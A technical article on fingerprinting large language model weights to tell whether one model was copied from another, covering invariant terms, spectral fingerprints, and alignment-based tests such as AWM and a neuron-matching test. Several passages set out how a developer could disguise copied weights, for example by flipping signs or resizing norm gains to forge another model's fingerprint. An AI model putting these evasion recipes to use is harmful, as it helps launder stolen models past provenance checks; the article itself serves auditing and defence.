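The rescaling multiplies the up projection by a constant and divides the down projection by the same constant, so their product does not change. It does not rescale the gate projection, so the product of the gate and down projections does change.

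Flipping the signs of a neuron's up and down weights leaves the block's output unchanged. It also preserves the product of the up and down weight matrices, but it can change the product of the gate and down matrices. For example, suppose a block with one input, one output and two neurons has gate weights 3 and −1, up weights 2 and 1, and down weights 1 and 2. Up times down is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, and gate times down is 3·1 + (−1)·2 = 1. After the signs of the second neuron's up and down weights are flipped, up times down is still 2·1 + (−1)·(−2) = 4, but gate times down is 3·1 + (−1)·(−2) = 5.

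In a full block, W_G W_D is a sum of one matrix per neuron, and flipping a neuron's sign negates its matrix. Suppose a developer flips a random half of the 11,008 neurons in a Llama-2-7B block. If the neurons' matrices are similar in size and nearly perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the old and new products is zero on average, with a typical magnitude of about 0.01. Folding does not help, because the flips change only the signs of weights and require no rotation or new gains.

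The Stanford experiment did not test this. The rescaling on its list multiplies all the up weights in a layer by one constant and divides all the down weights by the same constant. A positive constant doesn't change the cosine, but a negative one reverses its sign, so an otherwise exact copy scores −1.

For a gated model, the third term should therefore pair up with down and use the folded gain of the norm before the MLP:

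```
X diag(g) W_U W_D Xᵀ
```

This is also a derivation. Rotations, gain changes, reorderings, neuron rescaling and sign flips all cancel in this term, and rescaling the residual stream only multiplies the term by a constant.

The up–down term omits the gate weights, which make up a third of the MLP. Multiplying the gate projection by its transpose would include them. Reordering the neurons doesn't change W_G W_Gᵀ because P Pᵀ = I, and the neuron constants don't apply to the gate. With the gains folded in and the embeddings multiplied on both sides, this product is invariant to the same changes as the up–down term.

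But this product separates unrelated models badly. For random weights with Llama-2-7B's sizes, W_G W_Gᵀ is fairly close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and two such products from independent weights have a cosine similarity of about m/(m + d) = 0.73. The examiner would have to subtract that multiple of the identity from the folded product before multiplying by X. The result would still be an invariant, because rotating the stream leaves the identity matrix unchanged.

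## What do singular values and eigenvalues add, and what do they throw away?

Rotating the residual stream by R turns the product W_Q W_Kᵀ into Rᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ R. HuRef cancels R by multiplying by token embeddings on both sides. Another way to remove R is to compute the product's singular values or eigenvalues, which no such rotation changes.

The singular values of a matrix A measure how far it stretches vectors. As x runs through all row vectors of length 1, xA traces out an ellipsoid, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the lengths of its half-axes. For example, diag(3, 1) turns the unit circle into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1. The list of singular values is called the spectrum of A.

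An eigenvalue of a square matrix N is a number λ for which some nonzero vector x satisfies xN = λx, so that N only rescales x. Eigenvalues can be complex. For example, a quarter turn of the plane changes the direction of every nonzero real vector, and its eigenvalues are i and −i.

### The two invariance proofs

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition A = U Σ Vᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and Σ is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal. If R₁ and R₂ are any two rotations, then

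```
R₁ A R₂ = (R₁ U) Σ (R₂ᵀ V)ᵀ
```

A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the right-hand side is a singular value decomposition of R₁AR₂ with the same Σ. Because a matrix has only one list of singular values, rotating it on either side, or differently on both, does not change them.

For eigenvalues, suppose xN = λx and let C be any invertible matrix. Then

```
(x C)(C⁻¹ N C) = x N C = λ (x C)
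```

so λ is also an eigenvalue of C⁻¹NC, with xC in place of x. This is what happens to N when we describe the same map in another basis. The change of basis C can stretch as well as rotate, but its inverse has to appear on the other side.

Rotating the stream meets both conditions, because Rᵀ is the inverse of R. So the rotation doesn't change the singular values or eigenvalues of W_Q W_Kᵀ, and computing them doesn't require the embeddings.

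This removes the problems that came with choosing tokens. Two models with different vocabularies can be compared directly, and nobody can influence the result through the choice of tokens. Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, showed that this influence can be large. They used a genetic algorithm to search for token sequences that make two unrelated models look alike, and raised the similarity of HuRef's feature vectors for Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B from 28 to 95 per cent. (The attack works only if the accuser may pick the tokens, which HuRef's fixed selection procedure would prevent if someone enforced it.)

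### What a spectrum loses

The price is that very different matrices can share a spectrum:

| Matrix, by rows | How it relates to diag(3, 1) | Singular values | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), (0, 1) | the original | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| (2, −1), (−1, 2) | turned 45 degrees, consistently on both sides | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| (0, −3), (1, 0) | quarter turn on the right only | 3, 1 | 1.73i, −1.73i |
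| (3, 1), (0, 1) | a different matrix | 3.18, 0.94 | 3, 1 |
| (3, 0), (0, 2) | second coordinate doubled | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |

The third matrix has a cosine of zero with the first but identical singular values, so only the eigenvalues distinguish the two. The fourth has the same eigenvalues as the first but different singular values. The second matches the first in both, so someone with only these numbers could not tell a rotated copy from an unrelated matrix that happened to have the same singular values and eigenvalues.

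The last row shows the opposite weakness. Doubling one coordinate, which is not a rotation, changes both lists. A developer who can stretch a matrix without affecting the model's output can therefore change its spectrum.

For Llama-2-7B, W_Q W_Kᵀ has 16.8 million entries and only 4,096 singular values. The discarded numbers describe the directions in which the matrix stretches.

### Fingerprints from products

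GhostSpec, the method of Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, takes the singular values of two products in every layer:

```
M_qk = W_Q W_Kᵀ      M_vo = W_V W_O
```

The matrices C and B that a developer can insert inside a head cancel in these products, and reordering the heads doesn't change the sums. An invertible C that stretches the queries would, however, change the individual spectra of W_Q and W_K. In a test on a transformed Llama 2 chat model, comparing the spectra of the four separate matrices gave a similarity of only 0.26.

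To compare a layer of one model with a layer of another, GhostSpec first decides how many singular values to keep. It divides them by their sum, treats the results p₁, p₂, … as probabilities, and computes the effective rank

```
effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j log p_j)
```

The effective rank equals k for a matrix with k equal singular values and 1.75 for diag(3, 1). GhostSpec keeps as many singular values as the smaller of the two effective ranks, then shifts and scales each list to run from 1 down to 0. The distance between the layers is the mean squared difference between the lists, averaged over the two products. The scaling cancels any constant that multiplies a whole product, such as the scale of the stream.

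Models can differ in depth because a developer has removed or added layers. GhostSpec therefore computes the distance between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and searches for the best way to match them in order. Each layer of the shallower model gets a partner in the deeper one. Skipping a layer between two partners costs 0.002, while skipping layers at either end is free. Dynamic programming, which builds the best matching up layer by layer, finds the cheapest path. The final score depends only on the average distance D along that path:

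```
score = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−1000 (D − 0.00371)))
```

An exact copy has D = 0 and scores 0.9761, the highest possible value. The score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A lighter version of GhostSpec averages the kept singular values in each layer and correlates the resulting sequences over depth.

SELF uses singular values and eigenvalues together. For each layer, Zhang and Zheng form

```
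X_σ = W_Q W_Kᵀ      (singular values)
X_λ = W_Qᵀ W_K      (eigenvalues)
```

Inserting C turns X_λ into Cᵀ X_λ C⁻ᵀ, which is a similarity transformation, so the eigenvalues of X_λ stay the same. A rotation of the stream cancels inside X_λ because the two factors are multiplied along the stream dimension.

The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, even though their shapes differ in some models. For any matrices A and B whose products AB and BA both exist, if xAB = λx with λ ≠ 0, then (xA)(BA) = λ(xA), so AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. It follows that W_Qᵀ W_K and W_Q W_Kᵀ do too. SELF in effect describes one product in two ways, which together distinguish more than either does alone, as the third and fourth matrices in the table illustrate.

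SELF takes the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues by magnitude from each of the first eight layers, and scales each list to length 1. In the first version of the method, Zhang and Zheng also used W_V W_O and W_O W_V, and trained a small neural network to classify whether two fingerprints came from related models. They had few examples, so they made more by adding noise to fingerprints, deleting rows and columns, and masking entries. A later version drops the value and output matrices, which had weakened the separation between related and unrelated models. It also replaces the network with the sum of absolute differences between the two fingerprints, and classifies a pair as related if the sum is below 24. This rule is easier to check because the result no longer depends on how the network was trained.

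SELF relies only on queries and keys, which is a weakness in models that normalise them, because rescaling each head's W_Q separately changes both of SELF's lists. The same rescaling also changes HuRef's first term. GhostSpec has the same problem with M_qk but not with M_vo.

### Fingerprints from single matrices

He et al. use only the gate projection W_G. For each layer, they take its largest singular values (128 in their main setting), divide them by their sum, and compute the exponentiated entropy, the same formula as GhostSpec's effective rank. They then split the layers into eight consecutive groups and average within each, which gives eight numbers for a model of any depth. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their eight numbers.

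Using a single matrix is reasonable here because the singular values of the gate projection, W_G, are unusually hard to change through weight-space symmetries. Reordering the neurons multiplies W_G on the right by a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal and so preserves the singular values. Rescaling neurons affects only the up and down projections, and changes between queries and keys don't affect the MLP. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of GhostSpec on the separate spectra of W_U and W_D, which do change when neurons are rescaled.

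Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, combine two measures. The first, called Trace, computes one number from each weight matrix W in each layer:

```
t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)
```

This is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so computing it requires no decomposition. For each of the seven types of matrix in a layer, the values of t(W) across layers form a sequence. Trace interpolates the shallower model's sequence to match the length of the deeper model's, correlates the two sequences, and averages the correlations over the seven types.

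Rotations and reorderings leave every t(W) unchanged, but most invertible changes between queries and keys do not. If W_Q and W_K are both the 2 × 2 identity, C = diag(2, 1) turns them into diag(2, 1) and diag(½, 1). Their product is still the identity, but t(W_Q) rises from 1.41 to 2.24. A developer can also give t(W_Q) any positive value in each layer by multiplying that layer's W_Q by a constant and dividing its W_K by the same constant. This works with rotary position embeddings too.

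The second measure compares directions, which the spectrum discards. It takes the 256 leading left singular vectors of each matrix (the first 256 columns of U) and measures the angles between the subspaces that they span in the two models. With U_a and U_b for these columns, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of

```
U_aᵀ U_b
```

The cosines are 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Chen and colleagues average the three smallest cosines, then average the results over the three lowest-scoring layers and then over all the matrix types. This score falls as post-training moves the weights further, so they use it to distinguish models known to share a base.

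### Does the subspace part survive a rotation?

Rotating the residual stream changes the result of comparing left singular vectors. In the row-vector notation used here, the left singular vectors of W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_G and W_U lie in the residual stream. The rotation turns U_a into RᵀU_a, so comparing an exact copy with its source gives U_aᵀRᵀU_a instead of the identity. For a random rotation in a stream of width 4,096, the three smallest of the 256 cosines average about 0.002. An undisguised reasoning model made from Qwen3-4B scored 0.184 against its base, so the rotated exact copy would look far less related to its source than that model does to its base.

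Reordering the heads or neurons changes the left singular vectors of W_O and W_D, because those vectors lie on the head and neuron side of the matrices. (Many libraries store the transposed matrices, which swaps the left and right singular vectors but doesn't change the conclusion.) The score works only when the two models' coordinates match, and Chen and colleagues did not design it for disguised files.

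Comparing directions within a single file would avoid this. Let U₁ and U₂ hold the leading stream directions of the gate projections in two layers, with the norm gains folded in. After a rotation, they become RᵀU₁ and RᵀU₂, and

```
(Rᵀ U₁)ᵀ (Rᵀ U₂) = U₁ᵀ R Rᵀ U₂ = U₁ᵀ U₂
```

The angles between them are the same in the source and the rotated copy, so the examiner could compare the lists of angles. The algebra proves that the angles match, but it doesn't show how well they would separate real models.

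### New norm gains

None of the four methods folds the norm gains before computing its numbers. Suppose a developer replaces a gain g by g′ and compensates in the matrices that follow. With D = diag(g′)⁻¹ diag(g), the stored weights then give

```
W_Q W_Kᵀ → D W_Q W_Kᵀ D
W_V W_O  → D W_V W_O
W_G      → D W_G
```

If the developer flips only the signs of some gains, D is orthogonal and no singular value changes. The eigenvalues of W_Q W_Kᵀ also stay the same, because D is then its own inverse. Sign flips therefore do not affect GhostSpec, the current version of SELF, the gate spectrum or Trace, though they can reduce HuRef's cosines to zero. They would have changed the value-output eigenvalues in the first version of SELF.

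Changing the sizes of the gains alters the spectra. If the entries of D lie between ½ and 2, each singular value of W_V W_O can change by a factor of up to 2, and each singular value of W_Q W_Kᵀ by a factor of up to 4.

The gate fingerprint is especially easy to manipulate. Shrinking one entry of g′ makes the matching row of W_G very large, so one singular value dominates and the layer's number falls towards 1. A developer could choose how far to shrink that entry in each layer to give the eight pooled numbers almost any pattern, including a scaled-down version of another model's pattern. Since correlation does not depend on scale, the copy would appear to descend from that other model.

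The published invariance arguments do not cover this case. The proof by Wang and colleagues covers changes inside the attention heads. Zhang and Zheng add permutations of the residual stream, but in their test they move each gain along with its coordinate, which does not change the singular values.

Folding each file's own gains first removes D, so it repairs the spectra just as it repairs HuRef's terms. The following table shows what each measure ignores:

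| Change to the weights | GhostSpec | SELF (current) | Gate spectrum | Trace | Subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering heads or neurons | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stretching queries and keys | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rescaling neurons | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rotating the stream, all gains one | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| New gain sizes, not folded | no | no | no | no | no |
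| New gain sizes, folded by examiner | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last row assumes that the developer changes nothing else. For LayerNorm models, the examiner must also subtract the mean from the matrices that write to the stream.

### Decomposing the products cheaply

A full decomposition of a d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ steps, about 69 billion for d = 4,096. But the product for a single head has rank at most 128, so nearly all its singular values are zero. We can write each slice as a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 times a small square matrix:

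```
W_Q = O₁ T₁      W_K = O₂ T₂
W_Q W_Kᵀ = O₁ (T₁ T₂ᵀ) O₂ᵀ
```

O₁ and O₂ preserve lengths, so the nonzero singular values are those of T₁T₂ᵀ, which is only 128 × 128. This reduces the work to on the order of d · 128² steps, or about 67 million. The examiner can compute the nonzero eigenvalues directly from the 128 × 128 matrix W_QᵀW_K.

GhostSpec and SELF add up all the heads in a layer, which can raise the rank to 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues therefore use a randomised method that finds only the K largest singular values. The standard procedure multiplies M by a random matrix with slightly more than K columns, finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the result, and decomposes M restricted to those directions. It never has to form M itself, because M times a vector is W_Q times (W_Kᵀ times the vector). Extracting the fingerprint of an 8-billion-parameter model took 132 seconds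 on one consumer graphics card.

Grouped queries keep the rank lower. Zhang and Zheng repeat each key head for every query head that shares it, and the layer's product then becomes

```
W_Q W_Kᵀ = Σ_groups (sum of the group's W_Q slices) · (shared W_K slice)ᵀ
```

For Llama 2 70B, the 8,192 × 8,192 product has rank at most 8 · 128 = 1,024. The product also loses information because it depends only on the sum of the eight query heads in each group, so both GhostSpec and SELF would miss any difference between models that leaves these sums unchanged.

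### Can unrelated models have similar spectra?

At initialization, two independent random models have raw weights with a cosine near zero but almost identical spectra. This is because the singular values of a large random matrix follow a nearly fixed curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which depends only on the matrix's shape and the variance of its entries. A spectrum can therefore identify a model only by how training changes it from this curve. Wang and colleagues cite work by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, who found that the largest singular values of trained models depart from the curve and that fine-tuning mostly affects directions with small singular values. This supports keeping the largest singular values, but similar training could still produce similar departures in independently trained models.

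There are signs of this in practice. GhostSpec's correlation score for Qwen2.5-3B and the unrelated MiniMA-3B was 0.6097, just below the threshold of 0.61, although its main score separated them clearly. Trace gave a score of 0.93 to two Pythia models of different sizes, which share a training recipe but no starting weights. Chen and colleagues want Trace to detect this kind of similarity, but an examiner looking for copied weights has to rule it out as the explanation for a high score.

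With only eight numbers, unrelated models are even more likely to match by chance. If the eight pooled gate values of two models were independent normal random numbers, their squared correlation would exceed 0.9 in about one in 3,000 pairs. He and colleagues kept 64 singular values per layer and found that 4.4 per cent of 90 unrelated pairs exceeded this threshold. This is probably because gate spectra change with depth in similar ways in many models, so the eight numbers are far from independent.

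## Can the change be found and undone instead of cancelled?

An examiner who suspects a disguise can try to reverse it, which is usually called alignment. The examiner estimates the permutation or rotation that best maps the source onto the suspect, undoes it, and compares the two files entry by entry. Unlike invariants, which discard everything a disguise could have altered, alignment keeps every entry and shows which neuron went where. However, a search for the best match will find one even between unrelated models.

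### Undoing a permutation

Take the two-neuron file (3, −1, 1, 2) again. Written as pairs of incoming and outgoing weights, its neurons are (3, 1) and (−1, 2). Suppose a developer trains a copy a little further and swaps the neurons, so that the suspect's neurons are (−0.9, 2.1) and (3.1, 0.8). The inner products are:

| | Suspect neuron 1 | Suspect neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source neuron 1 | −0.6 | 10.1 |
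| Source neuron 2 | 5.1 | −1.5 |

Keeping the order gives a total of −2.1, and swapping gives 15.2. Swapping the suspect's neurons back raises the cosine between the files from −0.14 to 0.998.

With more neurons, choosing the strongest pair first can give a lower total similarity than another pairing would. Suppose neuron a has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with suspect neurons 1 and 2, while neuron b has 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing a with 1 leaves 2 for b, for a total of 1.0. The other pairing totals 1.6. Linear assignment finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For 11,008 neurons that is about 1.3 trillion steps, far fewer than trying all 11,008! possible orderings would take.

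In a transformer, the examiner must align the stream first, because a neuron's weights refer to stream coordinates. The embedding matrix is the natural place to start because each of its rows belongs to a known token. The examiner can line up the rows of the two models and then match the columns, which are the stream coordinates. The examiner can then identify the neurons by their gate weights, since changes inside a block can reorder the columns of W_G but not alter them.

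The watermark of Fernandez and colleagues relies on an easier version of this search. The provider keeps the original weights and uses a secret key to generate a short list of permutations for each block. Each customer's copy gets one permutation from each list. If a copy leaks, the provider applies every listed permutation to the original block and picks the result closest to the leaked block. Storing one byte per block takes a list of 256 permutations, so a chance match is much less likely than in a search over all possible orderings. Someone without the original weights has nothing to compare the leaked ordering with.

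### Undoing a rotation

For a rotation, the examiner looks for the orthogonal matrix R that brings AR as close as possible to B, where A and B are corresponding matrices from the source and the suspect. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. The squared distance is

```
‖A R − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(Rᵀ Aᵀ B)
```

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R. With the singular value decomposition AᵀB = U Σ Vᵀ, the trace becomes

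```
tr(Rᵀ U Σ Vᵀ) = tr(Z Σ) = Σ_j z_jj σ_j      with Z = Vᵀ Rᵀ U
```

Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum is largest when Z is the identity. The best rotation is therefore

```
R = U Vᵀ
```

For example, suppose A has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The quarter turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) changes A into B, which has rows (0, −2) and (1, 0). Then AᵀB has rows (0, −4) and (1, 0), which is diag(4, 1) times the quarter turn. So U is the identity, Vᵀ is the quarter turn, and the formula returns the rotation exactly. If training had also changed B's rows to (0.1, −2.1) and (0.9, 0.2), the formula would give a turn of 85.5 degrees instead of 90, because the best-fitting rotation would include part of the drift.

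To undo a rotation of the residual stream, the examiner can use the two embedding matrices, restricted to tokens in both vocabularies, as A and B. For an exact copy whose embeddings have full rank, this recovers the developer's rotation up to rounding. Rescaling the stream changes only Σ, so it doesn't affect the recovered rotation. The examiner then folds the norm gains in both files, rotates the source's other matrices by the same R, and matches the neurons.

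The matrices inside a head need separate fits. With rotary position embeddings, each coordinate pair of the queries and keys has one angle and one scale to estimate. The change to the values can be any invertible matrix, which ordinary least squares can estimate.

### Alignment for merging models

Much of the work on aligning transformers aims instead to merge two models by averaging their weights. Averaging two neurons with different functions is likely to ruin both, so the models have to be aligned first.

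Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, add rotations to this step. A head's query and key slices must turn together, so they look for the single R that minimises

```
‖W_Q,A R − W_Q,B‖² + ‖W_K,A R − W_K,B‖²
```

Applying the Procrustes formula to the sum W_Q,Aᵀ W_Q,B + W_K,Aᵀ W_K,B gives the rotation R that best aligns the two models' query and key slices. The value and output slices get their own rotation in the same way. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report that this matching substantially improves merged models on language and vision tasks. In a model with rotary position embeddings, an unconstrained R would generally change the attention scores, so the rotation would have to be fitted separately for each pair of coordinates that the embeddings rotate.

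Two models don't have to be related to merge well. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* aligns independently trained vision transformers and GPT-2 models well enough that mixing their weights raises the loss little or not at all. So merging well after alignment is not evidence that one model was copied from the other.

### Unrelated models also align

Zhu and colleagues tried to undo their own disguise by solving for the rotation that best maps a weight matrix of one model onto the corresponding matrix of the other. But this also aligned independent models, as did fitting the rotation to activations, so they judged the method unreliable.

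We can calculate how large this effect is for random matrices. The cosine between two random vectors of length d = 4,096 has a typical magnitude of 1/√d, or 0.016. If a neuron can choose among m = 11,008 candidates, the best match is much better than a typical one:

```
best cosine ≈ √(2 ln m / d) = √(2 · 9.31 / 4,096) ≈ 0.07
```

The formula gives a slight overestimate, and each candidate can be matched to only one neuron, so the average after linear assignment is closer to 0.06. Without alignment, the cosine between two random matrices of this size typically has a magnitude of only 0.00015. An examiner who did not account for the search would therefore mistake 0.06 for a result about 400 standard deviations above chance.

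Rotations have far more freedom to fit noise. The following figures are for random matrices with the sizes of Llama-2-7B:

| What the examiner fits | Matrix | Cosine between unrelated matrices after the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | W_Q | 0.0002 (typical magnitude) |
| One angle per rotary pair | W_Q | 0.014 |
| Order of the neurons | W_G | 0.06 |
| Rotation of the stream | E | 0.30 |
| Rotation of the stream | W_Q | 0.75 |

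Fitting a rotation to a single square matrix gives unrelated models a cosine of 0.75, which explains what Zhu and colleagues saw. The embedding matrix gives a lower cosine because it has nearly eight times as many rows to fit with the same number of free parameters.

The examiner should therefore run the same alignment on models known to be independent, preferably with the same architecture and similar training data, and use their scores as the baseline for the suspect's aligned score. Random matrices give only a lower limit for this baseline, because independently trained models also share some real structure. For example, words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings in any good language model.

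The examiner can remove most of the inflation by fitting the change on one part of the file and scoring it on another. For example, the examiner could fit R on the embeddings and compute the score on the attention matrices. If the weights are random and unrelated, R acts on W_Q as an arbitrary rotation, and the cosine falls back to about 0.0002. If one model is a copy of the other, the R that aligns the embeddings also aligns the attention matrices. This is a suggested repair to the rotation fit, and Zhu and colleagues do not report trying it. The examiner would still need baselines from independent models, but they should be much lower. Both of the published methods described next separate the fit from the score in a similar way.

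### AWM: fit on the embeddings, score on the queries and keys

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, a paper that the ICLR conference published in 2026, combine linear assignment with a similarity measure that ignores rotations. (Its first author also led the work on HuRef.) The method uses only E, W_Q and W_K:

1. Take the embedding rows of the tokens that both models share.
2. Compute the cosine between every column of the source's embeddings and every column of the suspect's.
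3. Use linear assignment on the absolute values to find the permutation of the stream coordinates, and read the sign flips from the signs of the matched cosines.
4. Apply this signed permutation to the source's W_Q and W_K in every layer.
5. Compare each matrix with the suspect's by unbiased centred kernel alignment, or CKA, and average the absolute values over all layers and both matrices.

If the models have different depths, the method computes the similarity between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, then pairs the layers using a second linear assignment.

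The third step is reliable because the vectors are long. With 32,000 shared tokens, the largest absolute cosine between unrelated random columns is about 0.02, while a derived model's columns should have cosines close to 1 or −1 with their counterparts in the original model. With only 100 shared tokens, the largest value expected by chance is about 0.4, still well below 1. This fits an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues reduced the overlap and found that the method still worked with about 100 tokens.

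Linear assignment deals with the stream side of W_Q and W_K. On the other side, a developer can turn each rotary pair by its own angle, and AWM makes no attempt to estimate these angles. CKA absorbs them by comparing only the inner products between rows:

```
K = W_Q W_Qᵀ
```

Replacing W_Q by W_Q U, for any rotation U, leaves K unchanged because U Uᵀ is the identity. CKA is essentially the cosine similarity between the two models' K matrices after correcting for their means, so a constant factor cancels too.

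CKA is not invariant to every change that rotary positions permit. Zeng and colleagues list only the rotations, but each pair can also be scaled by its own factor, which changes K. If the factors are drawn at random between ½ and 2 and the pairs contribute equally, the score for an exact copy falls to about 0.85, which would still be easy to recognise.

AWM also reads W_Q and W_K as stored, without the norm gains. If a developer flips the signs of half the gain entries and of the matching rows, the flip can't be detected from the embeddings, and half the off-diagonal entries of K change sign. The score of an exact copy would then drop to about zero. Folding the gains into both files before the comparison would prevent this.

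A general rotation of the stream is a harder case because it makes every column of the copy's embeddings a mixture of all the source's columns, leaving no true partners for the assignment to find. A Procrustes fit on the embeddings could replace the assignment, but AWM has no such step. Zeng and colleagues argue that RMSNorm prevents such rotations, but their proof, like Sweeney's theorem, does not cover the case where a developer folds the gains.

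### Why ordinary CKA scores unrelated matrices too high

The diagonal entries of K are the squared lengths of the rows, which are always positive. The off-diagonal entries are inner products between different rows, which scatter around zero in a random matrix. Two unrelated matrices therefore agree on the diagonal of K even if nothing else about them matches.

Take a random matrix with s rows of length about 1 and n columns. The s diagonal entries of K are close to 1, and the roughly s² others have a typical magnitude of 1/√n. The cosine between two such K matrices is then about

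```
s / (s + s²/n) = n / (n + s)
```

Subtracting the means, as ordinary CKA does, hardly changes this. With s = 200 and n = 8,192, the formula gives 0.976. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports the same value for unrelated data of that size and notes that REEF computes CKA between models' activations from 200 samples. For the query matrices of Llama-2-7B, where s and n are both 4,096, unrelated weights would score about 0.5.

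CKA scores can be misleadingly high. In *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), which is not about fingerprinting, untrained blocks of GPT-2 Small had a CKA of 0.98 with trained blocks of GPT-2 Large. The paper attributes the inflated score to the diagonal entries, which were much larger than the other entries in its data.

The unbiased version sets both diagonals to zero before comparing. Write K̃ and L̃ for the two matrices after that, and sum(M) for the total of all the entries of M. It computes

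```
h(K, L) = [ tr(K̃ L̃) + sum(K̃)·sum(L̃) / ((s−1)(s−2)) − 2·sum(K̃ L̃) / (s−2) ] / (s(s−3))

score = h(K, L) / √( h(K, K) · h(L, L) )
```

The second and third terms correct for the means. The score can now be negative, and for unrelated random matrices with 4,096 rows it stays within about 0.0003 of zero. Real independent models score higher. The 90 independent pairs in AWM's tests averaged 0.005 or less and reached at most 0.015, which is still a very low baseline for a method that begins with a search.

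Zeng and colleagues also ran their method with the biased version. They measured how far derived models scored from the average unrelated pair, in standard deviations of the unrelated pairs' scores. For fine-tuned models, this distance fell from 356 to 18.

### The Stanford test: match the neurons twice

Zhu and colleagues avoid the baseline problem in another way, because their test doesn't use the similarity that the matching achieves. It checks only whether two separate matchings agree. For each MLP block, the steps are:

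1. Run the same text through both models. For every neuron, record the output of the gate projection (before σ) and of the up projection at each token.
2. Pair the neurons of the two models by linear assignment on the cosines between their gate outputs.
3. Pair them again, this time using only the up outputs.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two pairings, and convert it to a p-value.

The rank correlation compares the partner numbers π(j) and π′(j) that the two pairings give to each of the m neurons:

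```
r = 1 − 6 Σ_j (π(j) − π′(j))² / (m(m² − 1))
```

The correlation r is 1 if the pairings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the gate outputs pair neurons 1 to 4 with neurons 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the up outputs pair them with 3, 1, 2 and 4. The squared differences add up to 8, so r is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

A developer who reorders the neurons of a gated MLP has to move each neuron's gate and up weights together. In a disguised copy, the search using gate outputs and the search using up outputs therefore find the same true pairing. Between independent models, each search still returns its best pairing, but there is no reason to expect the two pairings to agree.

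The large number of neurons makes the test very sensitive. If the two pairings agree on only a tenth of 11,008 neurons and are random otherwise, r is about 0.1 and the p-value is around 10⁻²⁵. Zhu and colleagues then combine the blocks' p-values with Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms.

The result is not strictly a p-value, because the calculation relies on an unproven assumption that the two pairings are unrelated when the models are independent. A neuron's gate and up weights develop together during training, so two independent models could conceivably form some neurons that match in both sets of weights. Across 141 independent pairs, however, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be.

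Zhu and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. The test gave 0.81 after 100 million tokens, then 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 after 1, 10 and 18 billion. None of these is close to the values for related models, and the decline could be chance, since four random numbers fall in descending order one time in 24. But the experiment would be worth repeating with longer training, because current models train on trillions of tokens.

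The pairing can also show which layers were removed when a model was pruned. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every block of one model with every block of the other and found a match for each of the smaller model's 28 layers. Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so Meta presumably removed those layers.

### The result on rotated models

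The matching test recognised all three of the disguised models on which HuRef's terms had failed. The table compares it with a simpler test by Zhu and colleagues, which matches neurons by their up weights and checks whether the pairing reproduces the stored order:

| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Matching test | Stored-order test |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (independent) | 0.049 | 0.595 |
| AmberChat (independent) | 0.941 | 0.460 |
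| OpenLLaMA (independent) | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| Llama-2-7B, disguised | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.517 |
| Vicuna, disguised | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.688 |
| Nous-Hermes, disguised | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.772 |

The matching test works here because it uses the neurons' outputs. Rotating the stream and changing the norm gains have effects that cancel before the gate and up projections produce their outputs, so each neuron in the copy has the same gate output as before. Its up output can change only by the constant factor that the developer moved into the down weights.

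A negative constant is a problem for the published matching, which uses the highest cosine rather than the highest absolute cosine. If a developer flipped the signs of all the up and down weights, every neuron's up outputs would have a cosine of −1 with those of its true partner, and the second pairing would miss every true match. Using absolute cosines, as AWM does for the embeddings, would fix this.

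One unresolved problem with the experiment is that its disguise includes query-key rotations that rotary position embeddings generally don't allow. These rotations cancel in the terms HuRef computes, but the matching test requires running the models, so a rotation that altered the attention scores in the first layer would also change the inputs to every MLP.

Zeng and colleagues give an example of a safe rotation, which turns all queries and keys by the angles for k extra positions. This has the same effect as moving the whole text k positions forward.

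Zhu and colleagues do not say whether they used only permitted rotations. The disguise left the fine-tunes' output divergences unchanged, which suggests that the disguised models still worked, and the disguised Llama-2-7B has a divergence of exactly zero from its source. An exact zero is a little surprising, because rotating stored weights normally leaves small rounding differences, so these divergences may be theoretical predictions rather than measurements. If the rotations did change the attention scores, the three disguised models were not working copies, but the test recognised them despite their altered activations, which is a harder task.

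## How well do these measures separate derived models from independent ones?

To test a measure, researchers need pairs of models whose history they know. They usually take a well-known base model, collect models that their developers say were derived from it, and add models that other organisations trained from scratch. The measure passes if a single threshold separates the derived pairs from the independent ones.

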